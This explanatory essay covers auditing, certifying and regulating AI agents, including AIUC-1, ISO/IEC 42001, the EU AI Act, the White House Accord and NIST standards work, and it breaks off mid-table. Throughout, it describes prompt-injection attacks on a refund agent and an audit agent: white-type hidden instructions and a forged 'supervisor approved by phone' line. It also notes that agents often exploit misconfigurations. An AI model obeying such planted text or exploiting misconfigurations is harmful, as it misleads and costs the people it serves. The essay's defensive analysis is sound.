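Suppose the March refunds reveal a real fault. When the payment system timed out, the tool tried again without repeating the approval check, and two refunds of more than $200 left without anyone's consent. The auditor might record this with two other findings:

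| Finding | Severity | Correction | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries skip the approval check | Serious | Send every retry through the check | The new code, a forced timeout in the contained copy, and a search of all payments for similar cases |
| The agent shares a login with an engineer's script | Serious | Give the agent its own account | The new permissions, and log entries under the new account |
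| Prompt version 17 went live without a recorded approval | Minor | Block unapproved prompts | A plan with an owner and a date, checked at the next audit |

As under ISO/IEC 42001, a plan is enough only for the minor finding. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for a record of each finding with an owner, a status, timestamps and proof of completion. They also call for a check that the fix works after deployment. The search for similar cases is easy to forget, but the shop needs it to find out how many unapproved refunds it has already paid, since repairing the code only prevents new ones.

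For AIUC-1, the auditor's report then goes to AIUC for the decision. According to Fin, a successful company receives the certificate, a badge for its website and an audit report that includes the evaluation results. The retailer should ask for the report, since the badge doesn't show the retry fault or how the shop fixed it. In AgentStripes, Naik and colleagues allow the developer to dispute any rating and require the report to record the dispute, the assessor's answer and any change that followed.

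### How long the result lasts

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AgentStripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An agent or product | A company's management system | One release |
| Term | 12 months | Three years | Until the next release |
| Scheduled checks | Technical tests at least every three months, and a yearly review of controls | Yearly surveillance audits | A new assessment before anyone reuses a result older than 12 months |
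| If the provider replaces the model | The next quarterly test covers the new model | The next surveillance audit can cover how the company handled the change | Ratings based on runs lapse |

A three-year term is reasonable for a management system, since a company's procedures change slowly. Certifiers can also act between the yearly audits, and ISO's rules for certifiers (2025) cover special audits, suspension and withdrawal. But a certifier can only act on a problem it hears about, and the shop has little incentive to report that its new model is easier to fool.

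The quarterly tests for AIUC-1 suit an agent better, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. Otherwise, a retailer looking in September at a certificate from the previous October might not know how the agent did in July.

AgentStripes' rule is the strictest and the easiest to justify, because nobody has assessed the new release. It is also expensive, since a company that releases weekly would need 52 assessments a year. Under AIUC-1's minimum, the same company could publish about 13 releases between tests.

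### A year with three changes

Suppose AIUC certifies release 3.2 of the refund agent in October 2026, against the July 2026 version of the standard. In February the provider retires the model and the shop switches to its successor. In May the shop adds a tool that sends customers a replacement kettle. In July 2027 a revised standard requires that staff be able to intervene in a case, which is optional in the July 2026 version.

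| Change | Test or check again | What can stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All tests of behaviour, both hostile and ordinary, and the prompts written for the old model | The auditor's reading of the payment tool's code, after one attempted $250 refund |
| New tool | The tool's permissions, limits and logs, attacks aimed at it, and a sample of the old tests | Controls on parts of the system that the tool can't affect |
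| Revised standard | Evidence for new or altered requirements | Test results, if the requirements and tests behind them are the same |

The new model should trigger tests immediately. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to document which changes to an AI system need formal review or approval, and a change of model belongs on that list. If the shop waits for the next quarterly test in April, the untested model will handle about 6,000 emails before then. The shop could reduce the risk by requiring approval for every refund until the results arrive.

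The new tool creates a risk that neither tool has alone. A customer could get both a refund and a replacement for the cracked kettle, even though each tool works as designed. The testers therefore have to test the tools together. They should also repeat some of the old attacks, because the new tool's description becomes part of the model's input and could change how it responds to an email.

The agent hasn't changed in July, so its test results still hold. To meet the new version, the shop has to show that an employee can stop a case halfway. Until then, it can say only that the agent meets the 2026 version. With quarterly revisions, a certificate can be several versions behind by the time it expires, even if the shop did nothing wrong.

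Under AgentStripes, the results would have lapsed in February and again in May, when the shop published new releases. The July revision would not affect an AgentStripes level. The shop's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could remain valid throughout, provided the shop handled all three changes according to its own procedures.

The AIUC-1 certificate expires in October 2027. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the yearly part of AIUC-1 as a review of operational, legal and technical controls. If the auditor starts this review by comparing the old scope statement with the current system, they will find a different model and an extra tool, and can then check that someone tested both.

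### Continuous assurance

A company that changes its agent every week can't keep its audits current by hiring more auditors. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes an audit result that software can recompute on a schedule or after a change. The paper takes the term "posture" from cybersecurity, where it means the state of a company's defences as monitoring tools currently measure it.

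The method starts with a claim that management is willing to answer for, such as "the refund agent pays only what our policy allows". The company splits the claim into objectives, lists the risks to each one and links each risk to pass-or-fail tests. Software calculates the share of tests passed, compares it with a threshold and uses a weighted average to rate the claim green, amber or red. Results for claims are combined into a result for the system, then for the organisation. At the fourth level, which Lupo and colleagues call the ecosystem, organisations share their results with regulators or industry bodies.

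A separate scale grades how ready an assurance framework is to work this way:

| Level | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No defined process |
| 1 | Checklists and static documents |
| 2 | Defined risks and controls, checked mostly by hand |
| 3 | Evidence that software can partly collect or evaluate |
| 4 | Continuous evidence and automated checks from end to end |
| 5 | Results that organisations can exchange, and audits that autonomous agents can run |

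Lupo and colleagues rated 13 existing frameworks on governance, operations and audit, and none reached Level 4 in all three. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework got a 0 for audit because it doesn't define an audit method. They gave their own framework a 4 in every area, but acknowledge that the rating scale, which they designed, could favour it.

Much of the refund agent's audit could run this way. Every night, a program could match all payments above $200 to approvals, compare the live settings with the scope statement and send 20 hostile emails to a contained copy of the agent. Suppose the provider replaces the model without notice and the attack success rate rises from 1% to 5%. The chance that at least one email succeeds would be 64% on the first night (1 − 0.95^20) and 95% within three nights, so the shop would probably have evidence of the change much sooner than if it waited up to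 three months. However, even at the old rate of 1%, at least one attack would succeed on 18% of nights, so the shop would need a rule for distinguishing chance successes from a change of model.

People still have to choose the claim, weights, thresholds and tests. The framework uses whatever results the tests return, so if the 20 emails are weak tests, the refund agent will be rated green every morning even if it isn't secure.

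So far, Lupo and colleagues have tried the framework only on an invented firm of 2,000 people that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and a custom agent. The firm claims that both maintain data protection and resist attacks.

| Part of the claim | Weight | Test scores | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 0.6 | File labels 0.78, leak prevention 0.85, logging 0.95, control of outside AI apps 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80, passed |
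| Resistance to attack and abuse | 0.4 | Simulated attacks 0.70, runtime protection 0.80, access control 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80, failed |
| Whole claim | | 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 | 0.818 | 0.80, passed |

The 0.70 means that 3 of 10 prompt injection attempts succeeded, but the framework still rates the claim "Green with Exceptions". Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can hide failures, and respond that the exception stays visible and obliges the firm to fix the failure. That helps the security team, but a director who sees only the colour will believe the agent resists attacks.

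The weights make this worse. If the firm labelled all its files and changed nothing else, the claim would stay green even if 62% of the attacks succeeded. Using the lowest result instead of the average, as some maturity models do, would avoid the problem.

The framework's reference software has not been written yet, and no company has reported using the framework. The nightly checks require only ordinary engineering, so the shop could start with those and leave out the overall score.

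### AI agents as auditors

Lupo and colleagues haven't built the autonomous audit agent that Level 5 calls for. The main argument for one is that an agent that checks every record can catch more than a person who checks only a sample, even if the agent makes more mistakes. Suppose 5 of the year's 100 large refunds have an approval that the customer's photo plainly doesn't support. A person who reads a random 25 will miss all five 23% of the time, even if they judge every refund they read correctly. An AI agent could read all 100. If it overlooked each bad approval with an independent probability of 20%, it would miss all five only 0.03% of the time (0.2^5).

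The assumption of independence is the weak point, because the five bad approvals may have the same cause, such as a photo of a different kettle model. An agent that can't tell the two models apart will miss all five, however much it reads.

The evidence on AI judges is mixed. The AgentStripes judges were consistent when given the same evidence, but not when the evidence changed. Naik and colleagues also cite studies in which models' judgments of whether code was correct agreed only weakly with test results, and judges comparing two candidates often changed their verdict when the order changed. An audit agent should therefore run the code wherever it can, rather than only give an opinion on it.

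The shop's customers can also attack an audit agent. To audit refunds, it has to read the emails in the log, including any with instructions hidden in white type. An attacker could add a second line saying that a supervisor approved the refund by phone, so the same email could deceive the refund agent in June and the audit agent in October. The audit agent should therefore accept evidence of approval only from the approval system, and should not be able to change records or close findings.

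Kashyap (2026) asks in the title, *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?* For now, the answer has to be a person. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors require education and years of work experience, which an AI agent can't have, so an agent can assist an auditor but not replace one. For AIUC-1, the accredited firm is responsible for the report, whatever tools its staff used.

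That person needs a way to check the agent's work without redoing all of it. One way is to plant errors, the same method that works for inattentive employees. If the agent finds all of 50 bad approvals hidden among the real records, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for errors of that kind is about 6%. The auditor should also reread a random sample of the cases the agent passed, since planted errors only cover mistakes that somebody thought of. Using a model from a different provider than the refund agent's would help, because the two would be less likely to have the same weaknesses. The provider of the audit agent's model can replace it too, so the firm has to plant new errors after every such change.

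## What the law requires

All the certificates and maturity levels described so far are voluntary, but European Union law requires an assessment for some uses of AI. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and bases most of its duties on what an AI system is for. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed several of its deadlines.

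The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name. The refund agent's provider is the shop, not the supplier of the language model. The retailer that buys the agent is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

### When an agent is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

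Neither annex covers refunds for kettles, so an agent that only pays refunds is not high-risk, and the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 don't apply to it. The shop still has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The agent's replies probably also need a machine-readable mark showing that AI generated them.

Now suppose the shop also lets customers ask to pay in instalments, and the agent decides whether they are creditworthy. Annex III lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, so the agent is now high-risk. The entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so checking for customers who repeatedly claim refunds on the same kettle would not have made the agent high-risk.

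A provider can argue that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. The shop can't use this exemption because it doesn't cover systems that profile people, and judging someone's ability to pay from their personal data is profiling.

The line in white type can cost the shop $10,000 through either version of the agent, but the Act requires only the version that judges credit to resist such attacks. The high-risk rules exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not a shop's refund budget. A retailer who wants evidence that the refund-only agent is secure has to ask for it in the contract or look for a voluntary certificate.

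### The deadlines in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, because the standards and the national authorities that companies would need were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the revised dates:

| Date | What starts to apply | Refund-only agent | Credit agent |
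|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules | Yes | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August | Yes, if it was on the market by then | Yes, if it was on the market by then |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | No | Yes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I | No | No |

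So in December 2026 the shop can sell the credit agent without a conformity assessment under the Act, although data protection and consumer credit law already apply to the agent.

Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. If the shop has lawfully sold one copy of the credit agent by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to release early and then change as little as possible. That probably won't work for long with an agent built on a rented model, because suppliers retire models quickly. A shop that kept an old model to preserve the exemption could also end up with an agent that is easier to fool than its competitors' agents.

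### What Articles 9 to 15 ask

| Article | Requirement | What the shop might do for the credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand | Set the highest acceptable share of hostile emails that change a credit decision |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Check whether approvals differ between groups of applicants with similar finances |
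| 11 | Keep technical documentation that shows compliance | Record the model version, prompts, tools and test results |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Store each application, tool call and decision |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions, including the system's limits | Tell the retailer how accurate the agent is and where it does badly |
| 14 | Let people oversee the system, override it and stop it | Give an employee the power to reverse a refusal |
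| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Attack the agent with hidden instructions and fix what fails |

Article 15 lists data poisoning and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, among other attacks. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but it requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and the hidden line fits that description well enough.

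The Act gives no number for any of this. Article 9 requires thresholds that suit the intended purpose, but the company chooses them. One company could accept a successful attack in every 100 hostile emails and another in every 10,000, and each could write a plausible justification. The law does require the company to set its thresholds in advance, which is useful.

Article 10 is hard to comply with for an agent built on a rented model, because the shop has never seen the model's training data. The omnibus helps a little. Under the amended Article 25, the shop and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the shop needs to comply, and breaches can lead to fines. The shop would therefore have a legal basis for asking how often the credit agent's model follows hidden instructions.

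The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, provides another way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. If the credit agent falls under that law and meets its essential requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part to the extent that the declaration made under that law covers it. The shop would still have to address accuracy and robustness separately.

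### Who carries out the assessment

For most uses in Annex III, including credit, the provider assesses itself, with no outsider involved. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the shop verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets the requirements, and checks that the way it designed and monitors the agent matches that documentation.

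Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a national authority, audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the notified body must approve changes that could affect compliance.

Among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body. Suppose the shop adds a phone line and the agent infers from callers' voices whether they are angry. That is emotion recognition, which falls under biometrics. The shop could still assess itself if it had fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission, covering the requirements. Otherwise, it would need a notified body.

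| What the agent does | Who assesses it under the Act |
|---|---|
| Pays refunds | Nobody |
| Pays refunds and decides on credit | The shop, under Annex VI |
| Pays refunds and reads emotions in callers' voices | A notified body under Annex VII, unless harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the requirements and the shop applies them |
| Works as a safety component of a medical device | Whoever the law on medical devices requires |

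This arrangement is hard to defend on grounds of risk alone. A system that guesses a customer's mood can require an outside assessor and one that makes credit decisions cannot, even though a wrong credit decision can do the customer more harm than a wrong guess about their mood.

The omnibus also lists codes that define which systems a notified body is competent to assess. "Agentic AI" appears under emerging technologies that no other code covers, while generative systems built on general-purpose models have their own code. The refund agent fits both descriptions. A notified body that plans to assess agents would be wise to apply for both codes, at least until someone clarifies the boundary between them.

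After a successful assessment, the shop signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the credit agent in an EU database and adds the CE mark, in digital form for software. By adding the mark, a provider declares that the system meets the requirements of the Act and of any other EU law that calls for the mark. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC 17000, the credit agent's mark would be based on a first-party declaration, not a certification. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so the retailer can see whether one was involved.

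Self-assessment under the Act still carries more weight than a company's claim to be "aligned" with a framework, because authorities can demand the technical documentation and fine a provider that breaches its duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The retailer must also assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights before it first uses the credit agent.

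### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Requirements such as "an appropriate level of cybersecurity" are too vague to test against, so harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them. Once it cites a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may also prove compliance another way, but this is usually harder.

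For the AI Act, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, does most of this work, and it is badly late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to speed up the work by letting a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in its public enquiry. The committee then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version, so the first edition of a standard could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

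CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the first standard, EN 18286, had been published. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The announcement calls the standard harmonised but doesn't mention a citation in the Official Journal, which the presumption of conformity depends on. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), listed it as "Not Harmonized" in June, before publication. The shop should therefore check for the citation before relying on EN 18286.

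Even with the citation, the standard would cover only how the shop manages its work. According to the July announcement, further standards will support risk management, cybersecurity and logging, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the standards still in development. The missing cybersecurity standard is the most relevant to the line in white type. Until it exists and the Commission has cited it, the shop cannot use a harmonised standard under the Act to gain a presumption that its agent is secure enough.

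The delay affects the two high-risk versions of the agent differently. The shop can do its own assessment of the credit agent with or without standards, so it loses certainty but keeps the simpler procedure. The agent that reads voices would need a notified body until the standards are complete.

### Why a voluntary certificate doesn't show compliance

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the shop's management system, while Articles 9 to 15 of the Act apply to the agent. The standard also lets the shop accept risks by its own criteria, but the Act is concerned with harm to applicants, and the shop can't accept that risk on their behalf. The certificate is still useful because much of the evidence behind it could go into the quality management system that Article 17 requires. But the EU needed a separate standard for that article, so the shop shouldn't assume that ISO/IEC 42001 is enough.

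AIUC-1 comes closer in some respects, since its testers attack the agent and their results could support the shop's case under Article 15. But it is a private standard and carries no presumption of conformity. AIUC treats ways for people to intervene (C009) and quality management (E013) as optional, while Articles 14 and 17 of the Act make human oversight and quality management compulsory for the credit agent. The shop could therefore hold a valid AIUC-1 certificate and still violate both articles.

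A table that maps a certificate's controls to the Act's articles can save the shop some work by showing which subjects overlap. The shop still has to check whether each control requires as much as the corresponding article.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. A change to the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts. Applied to the credit agent, the definition would probably work like this:

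| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | Probably, unless the shop planned for it or can show that compliance is unaffected | Credit decisions and resistance to attack may both change |
| A tool that reads applicants' bank statements | Probably | It brings new data, new sources of bias and another place to hide instructions |
| A refund cap of $300 instead of $200 | Probably not | Credit decisions stay the same |
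| Screening job applicants | Yes | The purpose is new, and Annex III lists it |

The shop has to test a new model before classifying the change. If the new model does as well as the old one on the accuracy, bias and attack tests, the shop can argue that the change doesn't affect compliance. If it does worse, the shop needs a new assessment and perhaps a different model. The tests account for most of the cost in both cases.

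For systems that keep learning after release, the Act doesn't require a fresh assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. By analogy, the shop might write into its first assessment that it will adopt a successor model only after that model passes a named set of tests at the original thresholds. It isn't clear that an authority would accept a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, but accepting one seems reasonable if the tests are demanding, because the alternative is to repeat the same tests in a fresh assessment every few months.

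A silent update is worse, because if the supplier swaps the model and keeps its name, the CE mark stays on a system that nobody has assessed. The shop's written agreement should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and to provide a fixed version wherever it offers one.

A change can also alter who is responsible. If the retailer substantially modifies the credit agent, or turns the refund-only agent into one that judges credit, the retailer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Adding one sentence to the refund-only agent's prompt could be enough, such as "offer instalments to customers who look able to pay".

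### Agents without a fixed purpose

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and documentation. This works for a refund agent, but much less well for a general office agent with a browser, an email account and access to spreadsheets. An employee might ask the same office agent to sort invoices and then to rank customers who have applied to pay in instalments. Only the second use is listed in Annex III.

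The employer has probably changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation for software it didn't build. Under the omnibus, the original maker must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the maker has clearly specified that its agent must not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough, and many makers will presumably include it.

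This rule is defensible because a maker can't test an agent for every task a user might give it, and shouldn't have to vouch for uses it has ruled out. But the duties then fall on the company that knows least about the agent. The rule also depends on the maker being consistent. If the maker's advertising shows the agent ranking loan applicants, that use is arguably part of the intended purpose even if the terms exclude it.

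The refund-only agent could drift in the same way without anyone intending it. For example, a customer might ask to pay for a new kettle in three instalments, and the agent might look through their past orders and agree. An instruction in the prompt makes this less likely, but it is safer to give the agent no tool for creating instalment plans and to exclude credit decisions in the scope statement.

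### The White House Accord

In the United States, the federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement with the largest AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on the companies' most advanced models:

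1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it gets into computer systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

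The White House later announced, on 3 December, that each company would form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

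The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor may accept the job without knowing what it will audit against. Each company also sets its own standards, so a company with easy standards could get a clean report sooner than one with strict standards.

In November Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, which audits against AIUC-1, criticised the Accord on related grounds. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the commitment to outside assessment but objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator could review controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published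 methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work.

The objection is sound, although Schellman sells accredited AI audits and rules of this kind would probably bring it business and keep some competitors out. ISO/IEC 42006 already bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, and the Accord could have included the same rule in one sentence. Accreditation is less certain to help, because the people best able to test whether a model will break into other computers may work at small research groups that have never sought it. Desai agrees that the work needs technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals, and warns that high costs could shut out smaller developers.

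The White House statement of 3 December, four weeks after Desai's article, is the closest thing to an official answer. According to Stan and The Jerusalem Post, it sets deadlines but includes no qualifications for auditors or test of independence.

The Accord matters to the shop only indirectly, because the auditors will examine the model supplier's safeguards, not the refund agent's prompts, payment tool or $200 cap. A published finding on how often the model follows hidden instructions would help both the shop and the retailer, but none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires the companies to publish their auditors' findings.

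## The technical standards a certificate depends on

Two certificates can use the same terms for quite different tests and controls. Suppose the retailer is choosing between refund agents from two suppliers, both with valid certificates that cover prompt injection, access control and logging. One supplier's tester sent 300 publicly known attacks, while the other's spent ten days inventing new ones. One agent pays refunds through its own account, and the other uses an employee's login.

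Two certificates can mean the same thing only if assessors share standards on six subjects: what an agent is, how to test it, which controls it needs, on whose authority it acts, what it records, and how its owner reports incidents. In the United States, much of this work is part of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which began in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open agent protocols, and research on agent identity and security evaluations. NIST's guidelines under the initiative will be voluntary, so a certifier would still have to turn them into requirements.

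### What counts as one agent

The model that summarises emails for the refund agent arguably isn't an agent under AIUC's definition, because it takes no actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI agent" as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously carry out actions towards a goal. ("SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI.) Such a system typically combines at least one generative model with software that gives the model tools, and it may contain sub-agents. The summariser could well count as part of the agent under this definition.

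*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), puts more weight on limited human supervision. If an employee approves every refund, it is debatable whether the shop has an agent in this sense. A public register of certified agents could therefore list the same software as one agent, two agents or none, and nobody could calculate the number of incidents per agent.

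Autonomy levels have the same problem, since the refund agent is at level 4 on one published scale and level 3 on another. Booth and colleagues mention a range from human approval to autonomous action but don't divide it into levels. Instead of giving a level, a certificate could state, for each kind of action, whether a person approves it beforehand, hears about it afterwards or does neither.

The vocabulary for attacks is more developed. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. Comments close on 18 December. Once the taxonomy is final, testers could at least use the same name for the same attack in their reports.

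### A common test method

Without a common method, a laboratory testing the agent in CAISI's experiments could have reported an attack success rate of 11% using known attacks or 81% using new ones.

A standard can't solve this by publishing 300 hostile emails, because developers would train their models to resist those 300. It can fix the procedure instead:

- how much the attackers know about the agent, and how many days they get
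- whether they may adapt their attacks after a failure
- how many distinct emails they send, and how often they repeat each one
- whether a success means that the model was fooled or that money moved
- what the laboratory must report, including the model version and the upper bound on the failure rate

The standards body would then have to test whether laboratories that follow the procedure get similar results. It could send identical frozen copies of the refund agent to five laboratories. If these reported attack success rates of 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 4% and 12%, whether the agent met a pass mark of 1% would depend mostly on which laboratory the supplier had picked. Some variation is unavoidable because the result depends on how inventive the attackers are.

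Official work on such a method has barely started. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released for comment on 24 November, covers evaluation practice for uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. It doesn't address whether a stranger's email can take over an agent.

### Lists of security controls

Without a common list of controls, two suppliers can both claim that their agents have a spending limit when one only states the limit in the prompt and the other enforces it in code. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for information systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that would select and adapt these controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. A supplier that cites the overlays should say which one it used and whether NIST had finished it.

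ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. Its status as a European standard doesn't by itself give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard can give under the AI Act.

Some of the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA would also suit the refund agent. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop it quickly. They also advise developers to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. But the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the practices are voluntary.

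Lists like these make it harder to forget a control, but an assessor still has to judge whether a $200 cap without a daily limit is adequate.

### Identity and delegated authority

Connecting the refund agent through the finance manager's login would be a common shortcut. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* reports that people often share their own passwords with agents. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. AIUC-1 already has controls for the agent's own account, but another company dealing with the agent also needs a way to check whose it is and what it may do.

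Many of the necessary standards already exist. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth 2.0 lets someone grant software limited access without handing over a password. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can narrow a permission to a particular action. The retailer could use these standards to give the refund agent permission, valid for five minutes, to issue one refund of up to $180 on one order. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the permission along a chain of programs and agents and help ensure that it narrows at each step.

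The harder questions are still open. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation so that the person can't later deny having given it. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

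In mid-November NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had published a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, but not yet the draft project description. It plans to produce a practice guide with an example built from commercial products, which would help the shop's engineers but wouldn't give a certifier a pass mark. Other groups are working in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March. That month the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, sent NIST its own analysis of the threats to agents (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026).

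### What a TRACE record can prove

An auditor who reads the shop's logs has to trust that nobody edited them and that the certified release of the software wrote them. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification meant to reduce how much the auditor has to take on trust. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work.

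For the refund agent, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The retailer runs the agent's software in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the cloud company's administrators can't read it. TRACE uses AMD's technology for this.
2. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key tied to the chip. Changing one line of the software would change the fingerprint.
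3. As the agent works, TRACE links that signed evidence to a record of the model, the policies that applied, the class of data involved and the tools the agent used.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one expected for release 3.2. The auditor then decides whether to rely on the result.
5. An entry in a transparency ledger makes later changes to the record detectable.

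TRACE assembles these steps from six existing standards, including SPIFFE, according to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026). Its reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems make many such downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many working agents produce records.

If a line in white type caused the refund agent to pay a fraudulent $200 refund, the signed TRACE record would accurately show the certified software, the approved policy and a permitted call to the payment tool, but not the fraud. A signed record also can't show that the policy was a good one. According to Poireault, OPAQUE's chief executive said that if TRACE were widely adopted, companies could limit what agents may do and prove what they had done, which overstates what TRACE can do.

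The rented model is another gap because it runs on the provider's computers, and the retailer's processor can attest only to the software that sent the request. If the provider swaps the model but keeps its name, the retailer's record won't show the change unless the provider supplies its own attested evidence. A forgotten script that pays refunds without going through the agent leaves no TRACE record, so the auditor still has to start from the bank's payments. The attestation is also reliable only if nobody has broken the chip's protections.

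### One disputed refund

A customer pays $180 for two kettles, and both arrive cracked. The customer tells their AI assistant to sort it out. The assistant has the passwords for the customer's email and their account with the retailer. It asks for a refund, and the retailer's refund agent pays. By then the same kettles cost $260. The customer says they wanted replacements and never asked for a refund, and the retailer's auditor has to find out who authorised the refund.

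| System | Record | What the auditor learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's inbox | A request from the customer's address | The sender had access to the mailbox | Whether a person or an assistant wrote it |
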